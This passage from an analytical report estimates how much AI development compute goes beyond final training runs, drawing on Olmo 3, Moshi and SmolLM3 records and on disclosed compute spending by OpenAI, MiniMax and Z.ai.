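Suppose an inspector has the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model and is lucky enough to have the token counts too. *Olmo 3* reports 5.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, whose weights Ai2 averaged, and 100 billion tokens of long-text training. That makes 5.8 trillion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the previous generation, estimates pre-training compute with the 6ND formula, and the inspector can do the same:

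C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Without the report, a reader using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would estimate 640 billion tokens and a ninth of this compute. Even with the report, there is some doubt about the total, because Morrison and colleagues list 6 trillion tokens for the same pre-training run and 50 billion for the long-text stage. Their figures would raise the estimate by 8%. The lower pre-training figure is probably right, since *Olmo 3* explains that the developers planned a pass through 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion.

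To compare this with the record, the inspector must convert FLOP into GPU-hours. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the value that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for the equally powerful H800. *Olmo 3* reports a utilisation of 41%. At that rate, 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 763,000 GPU-hours, but the stages in question took 1.10 million, which implies a utilisation of only 28%.

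Part of the difference comes from how utilisation is defined. *Olmo 3* reports a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, which is 38% utilisation by the 6ND formula, since the formula leaves out some of the arithmetic. The rest is probably lost time. The reported speed is from the end of each stage, after the engineers had made improvements, while the GPU-hours include slower periods, crashes and restarts. An inspector who uses a developer's advertised utilisation to convert FLOP into hours will therefore tend to underestimate the hours, in this case by about 30%.

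The table compares the inspector's estimate with the compute used by the whole programme. It assumes 28% utilisation throughout, which is too high for some of the work, as the next part explains.

| What is counted | GPU-hours | FLOP at 28% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Base training of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.10 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Base training of both sizes | 1.35 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
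| All final runs | 1.49 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Final runs and experiments | 8.34 million | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate for the larger model covers 13% of the H100 hours. The experiments in the other 87% also served the 7-billion-parameter model and all the released versions, so that share should not be assigned to the larger model alone. *Olmo 3* notes that Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. Dividing the experiments between models would require an arbitrary rule, so it makes most sense to calculate the hidden share for the family as a whole.

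*Olmo 3* also estimates that the first 32-billion-parameter Think model cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate is broader than DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure, since it includes learning-rate trials, evaluation and time lost to crashes, but it leaves out the development of the recipe. At the same price, all 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million, six times as much.

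### Reinforcement learning step by step

The inspector's estimate stops before reinforcement learning, a stage where FLOP and GPU-hours diverge sharply. For Olmo 3, each round works like this:

1. The system draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a batch has 128 prompts.
2. The generator, a set of GPUs running copies of the current model, writes eight rollouts for each prompt. A rollout can be up to 32,768 tokens long, and the average is above 10,000.
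3. A checker scores each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the answer with a known solution. For code, it runs tests. For open-ended chat, another language model acts as judge.
4. The system subtracts the average score of the eight rollouts from each one's score. A positive result means that the rollout was better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt.
5. If all eight rollouts got the same score, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. The system discards them and the generator writes others to fill the batch.
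6. The trainer, a separate set of GPUs, runs forward and backward passes over the remaining rollouts. It adjusts the weights to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
7. The generator receives the new weights and carries on writing.

Morrison and colleagues report that the trainer for the 32-billion-parameter Think model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. The 6ND formula includes the trainer's compute in step 6 but not the generator's compute in step 2, which is at least another 2ND for the same tokens.

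| Reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter Think | Generator | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 68,500 | 27,400 |
| Data-centre energy | 85,800 kWh | 12,100 kWh |
| FLOP for 18.7 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Implied utilisation | 0.5% | 3.7% |

The generator accounts for 71% of the GPU-hours and 88% of the energy, but only 25% of the FLOP. The FLOP share is a minimum because it excludes discarded rollouts. *Olmo 3* mentions an earlier method that generated three times as many rollouts as it used. At that rate, the generator would do as much arithmetic as the trainer, but its utilisation would still be very low.

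The cause is that a language model has to finish generating each token before it can start the next, and the chip reads the weights from memory again for each one. In training, the whole text is already available, so the model processes thousands of tokens in parallel. During generation, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers and little of it multiplying them. In a benchmark on eight older A100 chips, Ai2's final system used 43% of the available memory bandwidth but only 1% of the peak computing rate. Chips still draw close to full power while generating, about 600 watts for an H100.

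The trainer's GPUs were idle about 75% of the time because the generator could not supply rollouts fast enough, and they drew only 130 to 220 watts each. In one typical run, the trainer worked for 125 seconds of a 1,000-second round.

An inspector who knew the number of training tokens and treated reinforcement learning like pre-training would greatly underestimate its chip time. Converting 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 41% utilisation gives about 2,500 GPU-hours, but the stage took 95,900. The mistake hardly matters for the FLOP total, because reinforcement learning added only about 0.4% to the arithmetic of the model's base training, even though it made up 8% of the GPU-hours behind the model.

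GPU-hours for generation also depend heavily on software. In Ai2's benchmark, the system from the previous Olmo generation produced 881 tokens per second, and three improvements raised that to 2,949. The most important improvement let the generator receive new weights without stopping. One early reinforcement learning run took 14 days on nine servers to go through the dataset once, while the improved system took 7 days on five. Chip time fell by 72%, although each token still required the same amount of arithmetic.

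Long reasoning makes this stage much larger. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model beyond the shared base used 17 times as much energy as doing the same for Instruct, mainly because Think had longer rollouts and more rounds of training. Over the whole programme, including experiments, reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the H100 total. Morrison and colleagues expect that share to grow as developers train models to use tools over long sequences of actions.

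### Adding the generated data

Ai2 generated training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with MI250X chips. Models wrote reasoning examples for fine-tuning and pairs of better and worse answers for preference tuning. They also attempted the reinforcement learning prompts so that Ai2 could drop the ones that were too easy. Morrison and colleagues keep the 4.87 million MI250X hours used for this work separate from the rest because an MI250X hour and an H100 hour represent different amounts of computing.

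A rough conversion is possible. An MI250X card contains two dies, separate pieces of silicon that software treats as two GPUs, and the paper counts hours per die. Its emissions figure confirms this: 4.87 million hours at 200 watts per die, with the overheads above, gives the reported 675 tonnes of CO₂. Assuming a peak of 3.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the card in 16-bit arithmetic, each die has a peak of 1.915 × 10¹⁴:

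4.87 million × (1.915 × 10¹⁴) / (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.94 million H100-hours

Adding this brings the total to 9.28 million H100-hours, the total-to-final ratio to 6.2 and the hidden share to 84%. The paper's grand total of 13.2 million adds the raw hours together, which would give a ratio of 8.9 and a hidden share of 89%. This overstates the hidden share because it counts each MI250X die as a full H100.

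Peak rate is only one possible basis for the conversion. Morrison and colleagues put the power draw at 200 watts for a die and about 600 watts for an H100 on equivalent work, so an energy-based conversion gives 1.62 million H100-hours. By energy, data generation used slightly more than all the final runs combined. (That comparison is approximate, since the paper applies the overheads of a commercial data centre in Texas to Frontier.)

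Data generation may be much smaller when measured in FLOP. If the dies ran at 28% utilisation, like the H100s in pre-training, they performed about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of the base training for both models. If they ran at only 1%, as in Ai2's benchmark, they performed 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of base training. The true figure is probably between these, because a system that generates data in bulk can handle more texts at once than one that has to keep a trainer supplied.

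The record also covers only Ai2's own use of chips. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other developers' models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Ai2 also reused reasoning examples from public datasets and sent some work to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ran on someone else's hardware. The 8.34 million hours include none of the compute used to train those teacher models. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 and its base model took about 2.9 million H800 GPU-hours, twice as many as all of Olmo 3's final runs. Attributing any of that to Olmo 3 would raise its hidden share.

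### The ratio in GPU-hours and in FLOP

Laws and treaties about training compute usually count FLOP, but Ai2's record counts GPU-hours. Converting the total-to-final ratio from one to the other requires the utilisation of the experiments relative to that of the final runs. Olmo 3's experiments took 4.61 times as many GPU-hours as its final runs, so, leaving out data generation:

total-to-final ratio in FLOP = 1 + 4.61 × (utilisation of experiments / utilisation of final runs)

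| Basis, without data generation | Total-to-final ratio | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 5.6 | 82% |
| Energy | 5.3 | 81% |
| FLOP, equal utilisation | 5.6 | 82% |
| FLOP, experiments at half the utilisation | 3.3 | 70% |
| FLOP, experiments at a quarter of the utilisation | 2.2 | 54% |

Lower utilisation in the experiments makes the hidden share smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because each experimental GPU-hour then contains less arithmetic. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's observation that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs, but mistakenly conclude that the gap would be "even larger" in FLOP. Denain and Wu, who study how AI companies divide their spending on compute, warn that research could involve fewer FLOP than final training for the same spending, since experiments bring failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

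It is hard to say how much less efficient Ai2's experiments were, because the published tables give their hours and emissions but no token counts. The energy data suggest that the chips were rarely idle, since a GPU drew about 580 watts on average during experiments and 630 watts during final runs. But power draw is a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip does. The generator drew 600 watts at about 1% utilisation. Small experiments can also be efficient. *Olmo 3* reports slightly higher utilisation for the 7-billion-parameter model (43%) than for the larger one (41%).

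The record allows one correction, for reinforcement learning, which took 19% of the experimental hours and 8% of the final ones and had very low utilisation in both. If reinforcement learning experiments were as inefficient as the final run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and everything else ran at 28% utilisation, the ratio in FLOP would be about 5.1. Any further reduction depends on how the pre-training and mid-training experiments ran. The final runs would make up more than half of the FLOP only if the experiments' average utilisation were below 22% of that of the final runs, or roughly 6% of peak. That seems unlikely for work that was mostly ordinary training of smaller models. A ratio between 3.3 and 5.1 is a reasonable guess.

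Estimates for other companies face the same difficulty in reverse, because Denain and Wu start from FLOP and must assume a utilisation rate to calculate the cost of final runs. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. The generator and trainer of the 32-billion-parameter Think model together ran at about 1.4%, near the bottom of the appendix's range. If that is typical, a given amount of reinforcement learning takes more chip time than most of their assumptions imply.

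### How the hidden share grew from earlier Olmo models

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell compare their 82% figure with about 50% for earlier Olmo models and present the difference as growth in the compute used for experiments. That compute did grow, but the earlier figure was below 50%.

It comes from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which studied models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. The 813 experimental runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh, and the final runs used 913 MWh. The abstract correctly says that development amounted to about 50% "of that of training" (459 against 913 MWh), but the later paper reports this as 50% of total compute. Experiments used one third of the total, 459 of 1,372 MWh, and the total-to-final ratio was 1.5.

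Work other than the final runs took 41% of the 1.65 million GPU-hours the study reports, but this share is probably a little too high. It leaves 970,000 hours for the final runs, which used 913 MWh, an average of 940 watts per GPU. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the data centre's overheads. One of the models was trained on a different supercomputer, LUMI, and the study most likely counted its energy but not its hours.

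The one-third figure has a problem of its own. The list of final runs includes six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Moving their 84 MWh to the other side raises the experimental share of energy to 40%. Depending on the unit and on where those six models belong, the hidden share for the earlier models was therefore somewhere between a third and two fifths, and it roughly doubled with Olmo 3. (The energy totals of the two studies are not directly comparable, because only the later one includes the factor of 1.74 for other computing equipment.)

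Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to a longer pipeline. They argue that a developer who only pre-trains has one major round of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 had at least six stages that each needed their own. Their stage-by-stage table only partly supports this. Without supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's hidden share would still be 79%. Experiments for mid-training and data mixing alone took 2.42 million GPU-hours, more than three times as many as all the experiments on the earlier models. Most of the increase came from a more thorough search for good training data, so a developer that releases only a base model could have a hidden share almost as large as one that also trains a reasoning model.

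## Moshi and SmolLM3: how a novel design raises the hidden share

Olmo 3 has a fairly conventional design and a hidden share of 82% of GPU-hours. Two other well-documented projects had hidden shares above and below that. The French laboratory Kyutai spent less than 4% of the compute for its speech model Moshi on final training, while Hugging Face spent 63% of the compute it recorded for SmolLM3, a small language model, on the final run. Novelty probably explains much of the gap, since Moshi was a new kind of model and SmolLM3 was a variation on a familiar one, but the two records also cover different kinds of work.

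### What Kyutai's logs show

Moshi has 7 billion parameters and holds spoken conversations in real time. It has a conventional text model as its language backbone, a tokenizer that converts sound into tokens, and a main speech model. Kyutai also trained a variant of the speech model to generate training data.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used Kyutai's records to reconstruct the compute used across the whole Moshi project. The total was 3.26 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 372 GPU-years. That is more than the 2.79 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for the final run of V3, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters as Moshi.

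The logs cover 3,534 runs. Sorting them into categories requires knowing why Kyutai started each one and what became of it. A Kyutai researcher extracted the data and helped interpret it. For the language backbone, the study had only totals, which Kyutai supplied separately.

| Category | What it includes | Share of compute | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | One run per training phase, whose result Kyutai deployed | under 4% | 0.12 million |
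| Design and tuning | Early experiments, earlier versions and the search for good settings | 71% | 2.3 million |
| Failed runs | Runs discarded because of bugs, wrong configurations or poor settings | 10% | 0.33 million |
| Debugging | Runs for finding and fixing errors | 3.9% | 0.13 million |
| Ablations and safety analyses | Tests of the design and of the model's safety | 11% | 0.36 million |

The figures for individual parts of the model imply that final training took about 3.8% of the total, which makes the total-to-final ratio 26.

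Some of the boundaries between categories are debatable. A run with poorly chosen settings counts as failed, although its result also helps the developers choose better ones. Kyutai ran most of the ablations after it had finished training the final model, so they supported the research paper more than the model. Leaving out all the ablations lowers the ratio only to about 23. Evaluating models during training used 10% of the compute, which overlaps with the other categories because runs of every kind included evaluation.

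### Familiar and new parts of the same model

The share of compute that went into final training varied widely between the parts of Moshi.

| Part and training phase | Final run as share of its total | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Speech model, pre-training | 3.9% | 26 |
| Speech model, post-training | 0.9% | 111 |
| Speech model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
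| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9.4 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Tokenizer | 0.9% | 111 |

The ratio for the speech model as a whole was about 40. The speech model took almost 60% of the project's compute but only about two fifths of the final training compute. Early experiments took another 25% of the project's compute. Since the study attributes them to the novel parts of the design, adding them to the speech model would raise its ratio above 50.

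The language backbone is a useful comparison because the same laboratory built it for the same project. Its ratio of 6.5 is close to Olmo 3's 5.6. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference between text and speech models to how much was already known in each field. Developers of text models have years of published results and scaling laws, so they can test ideas on small models and predict the results on large ones. Speech-to-speech models had no comparable body of research, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at full scale.

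The data generator is evidence for this explanation. It is nearly the same model as the speech model, with slightly different post-training and fine-tuning, and Kyutai developed it after solving the main design problems. The ratio for its post-training was 9.4, compared with 111 for the speech model's. Part of that drop comes from how experiments were counted, because those that helped both models were counted only towards the speech model.

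Comparing ratios for individual parts has limits. The tokenizer's ratio matches the highest in the table, but its runs were so small that they hardly affected the total. When a final run uses little compute, even modest experiments produce a large ratio.

### A few large experiments used most of the compute

Outside the language backbone, 13% of the runs (about 460) used 89% of the compute. Each of these took more than about a GPU-month, or 730 GPU-hours. Another 42% of the runs took less than a GPU-day each and contributed almost nothing to the total.

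Failed runs and ablations used similar amounts of compute in total, although there were far more failed runs. Kyutai had 1,472 failed runs and stopped most of them quickly, so they averaged little more than 200 GPU-hours each, and only four exceeded a GPU-year. The 80 ablation runs averaged about 4,500 GPU-hours each, and 13 exceeded a GPU-year.

Kyutai pre-trained the speech model at roughly full scale about ten times. By the study's percentages, the final pre-training run took about 44,500 GPU-hours, or five GPU-years. Pre-training runs of more than five GPU-years used about 490,000 GPU-hours in total, eleven times as much.

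Anyone with access to the cluster's records would notice runs of this size. Kyutai's main cluster had 1,016 H100s, and a five-GPU-year run would occupy all of them for almost two days. An inspector could account for most of the compute by following the largest 460 jobs, without examining thousands of small ones.

A rule based only on the size of individual runs could still miss them. At 40% utilisation, the whole project would come to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but all the pre-training runs above five GPU-years add up to only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A reporting threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would therefore cover none of those runs.

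### SmolLM3's smaller experiments

SmolLM3 is a text model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face released in July 2025. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a compute breakdown for its pre-training:

| Work | GPUs and days | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 384 for 30 days | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 for 15 days | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 for 10 days | 46,080 |
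| Restart and debugging | 384 for 3 days, 192 for 4 days | 46,080 |
| Total | | 437,760 |

Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, which gives a total-to-final ratio of 1.58 and a hidden share of 37%.

These numbers are approximate. The playbook's table lists 15 days of pre-training ablations, but its text gives 20, which would raise the ratio to 1.67. The 30 days for the main run also include downtime. Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), gives 24 days of training, which is consistent with the reported training speed. If the other six days count as overhead instead of final training, the ratio rises to 2.0, or to 2.1 with 20 days of ablations.

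Most of the experiments were far smaller than the final run. The team ran more than 100 ablations, and a typical one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs, or about 300 GPU-hours. Others used the full 3-billion-parameter model but only 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion in the final run. To test data that would enter late in training, the team took a saved copy of the model from the main run at about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on a new mixture for 50 billion more.

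The largest single loss of compute came from a bug that these tests had missed. SmolLM3 was too large to train on one GPU with the team's setup, so the engineers split each copy of the model across two. Their software gave both GPUs the same random seed, so the starting weights in the two halves were correlated. The loss curve looked normal, but after about a trillion tokens, evaluations showed the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same point. The team confirmed the cause by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, then fixed the seeds and restarted training.

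Training on the abandoned trillion tokens took 1.8 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 9% of the compute for the final run. The released weights contain no evidence of this training, because the new run started from fresh random weights.

### What the SmolLM3 account leaves out

The table covers only pre-training and the experiments around it. Hugging Face later trained the model on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples, fine-tuned it on another 8 billion and applied preference tuning. The final versions of these stages took little compute. The reasoning stage used about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, just over 1% of pre-training. But the team also tested data mixtures, learning rates and training methods, and the table omits those experiments. For the reasoning stage alone, the team used 64 GPUs and spent about a week monitoring the runs. If the GPUs were busy throughout, that would add about 11,000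 GPU-hours.

Some of SmolLM3's post-training data came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuning set contains 0.8 billion tokens with reasoning, and by the 2ND formula, generating that many with Qwen3-32B would take only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But training Qwen3-32B on roughly 35 trillion tokens took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 33 times as much as SmolLM3's final run. Attributing even a tenth of that to SmolLM3 would more than triple its total.

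The account also excludes earlier projects, which included some of the experiments behind SmolLM3. Hugging Face already had a training recipe from SmolLM2, and its work on that model had identified the best available sources of English, mathematics and code data. The team had built several of those datasets itself. When it tested mixtures of two large web datasets for SmolLM3, the best proportions matched those it had found for SmolLM2.

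### An estimate from 2024

Before records like these existed, analysts had to guess the ratio from scattered evidence. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, needed it to estimate the development costs of four large models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They put the total-to-final ratio between 1.2 and 4, with 90% confidence and a median of 2.2. Their evidence came from four places:

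- **GPT-3.** OpenAI also trained smaller versions of this 2020 model, which took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. That gives a ratio of at least 1.14 before counting any failures or other experiments.
- **OPT-175B.** Meta built this model to replicate GPT-3, and its developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- **BLOOM.** This 176-billion-parameter model came from a large open collaboration that Hugging Face launched. Cottier and colleagues calculated that 63% of its compute went into smaller models, for a ratio of 2.7.
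- **Meta's wider infrastructure.** A published estimate gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training. The ratio would be 1.5, but "training" here included some tuning and retraining.

Cottier and colleagues set the upper end at 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. The median follows from the two ends of the interval. They used a log-normal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of those ends, √(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2.

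The BLOOM evidence is also less clear than it seems. Elsewhere in the same paper, the final run accounts for 37% of the project's energy, which leaves the same 63% for everything else, not necessarily just smaller models. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite the same underlying study of BLOOM for a final-run share of 31% of compute, counting only work on the cluster that trained the final model, which gives a ratio of 3.2.

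Later records cover a much wider range. SmolLM3's pre-training falls inside the interval, as do the earlier Olmo models at about 1.5, but Olmo 3 and Moshi are well above it. The estimate may still be right for the models it was meant for, because they were much larger and repeating a final run at that scale would have been harder to afford. But the interval is a poor guide to AI development in general, especially for unfamiliar designs.

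### Is novelty really the cause?

| Project or part | Final training (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pre-training only | 276,000 | 438,000 | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | 1,490,000 | 8,340,000 | 5.6 |
| Moshi, language backbone | 71,000 | 456,000 | 6.5 |
| Moshi, speech model | about 50,000 | 1,960,000 | about 40 |

Project size does not explain the pattern. Olmo 3 had by far the largest total but a middling ratio, and SmolLM3 had a much lower ratio than Moshi's language backbone despite a similar total. Within Moshi, the final run of the backbone was only 1.6 times as large as the final pre-training of the speech model, yet the speech model's pre-training had a ratio four times as high as the backbone's. The time and chips available to a developer probably do matter. Hugging Face had about three months for SmolLM3 and used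 half its training cluster for ablations. With more time or more chips, it might well have run more ablations.

The number of training stages does not explain the difference well either. The speech model went through three phases and the backbone is listed with one, but the fourfold difference remains when only pre-training is compared. Olmo 3's hidden share also stays at 79% without its post-training stages.

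Incomplete logging accounts for some of the gap between projects. Kyutai's records include brief debugging jobs and runs that failed almost at once, which other developers may never count. Without debugging, failed runs and ablations, Moshi's ratio would still be about 20. For SmolLM3 to match Moshi's overall ratio of 26, Hugging Face would have had to use 7.2 million GPU-hours, which is sixteen times what it recorded and more than two years of work for its 384 GPUs. Poor records for Moshi's language backbone could also exaggerate the contrast within the project, but for the backbone's true ratio to be 40, Kyutai would have had to miss about five sixths of its compute.

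Moshi's design was unfamiliar to the field, and Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier models to build on. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that the laboratory's newness also raised the ratio, since an established laboratory can leave earlier research out of a new project's account. Moshi's language backbone helps to separate the two effects, because it was also an early Kyutai model but had a conventional design. Its ratio was 6.5. Starting from scratch may therefore explain much of the difference between SmolLM3 and the backbone, while the unfamiliar design is the more likely reason for Moshi's further rise to 40.

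This evidence comes from very few projects, and Olmo 3 shows that a thorough search for training data can produce a high hidden share without a novel design. An inspector can often recognise an unusual architecture from a model's configuration file and should then expect a lot of hidden compute. A conventional architecture is much less informative, because SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both have one and their ratios differ by a factor of 3.5.

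## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: final runs as a share of company spending

The records from Ai2, Kyutai and Hugging Face each cover a single project. Larger commercial developers rarely disclose GPU-hours, but a few have disclosed their compute spending to investors or in the documents required for a stock exchange listing. Denain and Wu used such figures for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and divided it by the company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

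| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

These are shares of money. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably larger, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

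### Turning FLOP into dollars

Epoch AI keeps a database of estimated training compute for published models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took most of their FLOP figures from it and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed that the companies used H800s and achieved a utilisation of 15 to 35% in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The result for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP varies almost fivefold:

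| Utilisation | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 0.80 million | $1.2 million |
| 23% | $2.12 | 1.23 million | $2.6 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 1.87 million | $5.6 million |

The middle row uses the geometric mean of each range. Its utilisation matches the 23% calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3, which was also trained on H800s, so the utilisation range looks reasonable.

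Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find out how much these uncertainties affect the final share. The simulation calculates the cost 50,000 times, each time with a random utilisation, price and, where a model's training compute is unclear, FLOP count. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. In each round, all of a company's models get the same price and utilisation, because a company that pays a high price for one run probably pays it for the next. Separate random values for each model would partly cancel out and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

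Even if every FLOP count were exact, uncertainty about utilisation and price would leave the middle 90% of results running from about half the central estimate to about twice it. The total is also what the company actually paid, while the cost of the final runs is based on an assumed hourly rate. If MiniMax paid only $1.50 an hour, its share would fall from 22.6% to about 16%.

The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, with geometric means of 10% in the main text and 3.2% in the appendix, so the same computation costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. Switching from the main text's range to the appendix's raises a model's estimated cost by 5% if reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of its FLOP, and by 44% if it accounts for 10%. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail and probably gives the range that Denain and Wu used. Its range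 also fits Olmo 3's record better. If the published shares come from the main text's range instead, they are probably too low for MiniMax and Z.ai.

### OpenAI's final runs

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which used a different method for the largest item. This was GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of its cluster than about its FLOP, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With the geometric mean of each range:

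63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for about four fifths of OpenAI's $480 million. The other models probably cost much less, although Epoch AI knew less about them. It assumed 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo. For reasoning models such as o1 and o3, it assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from.

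Even with these wide ranges, final runs were very likely a minority of the spending. If every model were at the top of its range, chips cost $3 an hour and the FLOP-based estimates used 35% utilisation, the final runs would cost about $1.7 billion, or 35% of $5 billion.

### OpenAI's $5 billion

OpenAI has not published its total. The number comes from reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of 2024 is a projection. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. A further $1 billion was research compute amortised over "multiple years".

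To amortise a cost is to spread it over several years in the accounts. If OpenAI spreads research spending evenly over two years, a charge of $1 billion in 2024 could represent $2 billion of actual spending that year. Epoch AI made this assumption and added the result to the $3 billion. The two-year schedule is a guess, but other schedules change the share only moderately:

| Amortisation period | Research compute in 2024 | Total R&D compute | Share for final runs |
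|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12% |
| Two years | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Four years | $4 billion | $7 billion | 6.9% |

The calculation also assumes that the whole charge comes from 2024 spending. Under a two-year schedule, the charge would also include half of any research spending from 2023, so the 2024 amount would be smaller and the share for final runs larger. But even if OpenAI had spent nothing on research compute beyond the $3 billion for training, final runs would have made up only 16% of the total.

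Epoch AI checked the totals against other evidence. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly made large losses, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion. This is consistent with the reported compute spending but does not help divide that spending between research and final runs.

### The Chinese companies' totals

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending to go public, so their totals should be more reliable than OpenAI's. But Epoch AI's publications give different periods for MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. A separate Epoch AI breakdown, citing MiniMax's prospectus, gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the previous quarter, the twelve-month total was $189 million and final runs made up about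 17% of it.

Z.ai's numbers are similarly uncertain. The separate breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the second half of 2024. Spending could have risen more than fivefold from one half to the next, or the period given for one of the figures may be wrong. If Z.ai spent $183 million in both halves, the share for final runs falls from 12.3% to about 7%.

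The total for Z.ai is also incomplete because it includes fees paid to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owned. Denain and Wu believe that most of Z.ai's R&D ran on rented compute, but adding the owned hardware would lower the final runs' share further. MiniMax used only cloud services, so its total does not have this gap.

### Matching the spending to the models

Companies spend money on a model before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each year of spending with the models released in a twelve-month window shifted one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025.

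The one-quarter lag is a rough guess, and the right lag varies between models. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, five months before its release. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI may have paid for part of its training in 2023, outside the spending period. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, moving the spending period one quarter later raises a twelve-month total by about a third.

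The release date of a single large model matters more. The window for OpenAI closed at the end of March 2025, a month after GPT-4.5 came out. If OpenAI had delayed the release until April, the same method would have excluded the model, and the share for final runs would have been about 2% instead of 9.6%, even though OpenAI's use of compute in 2024 would have been the same.

### One video model behind MiniMax's high share

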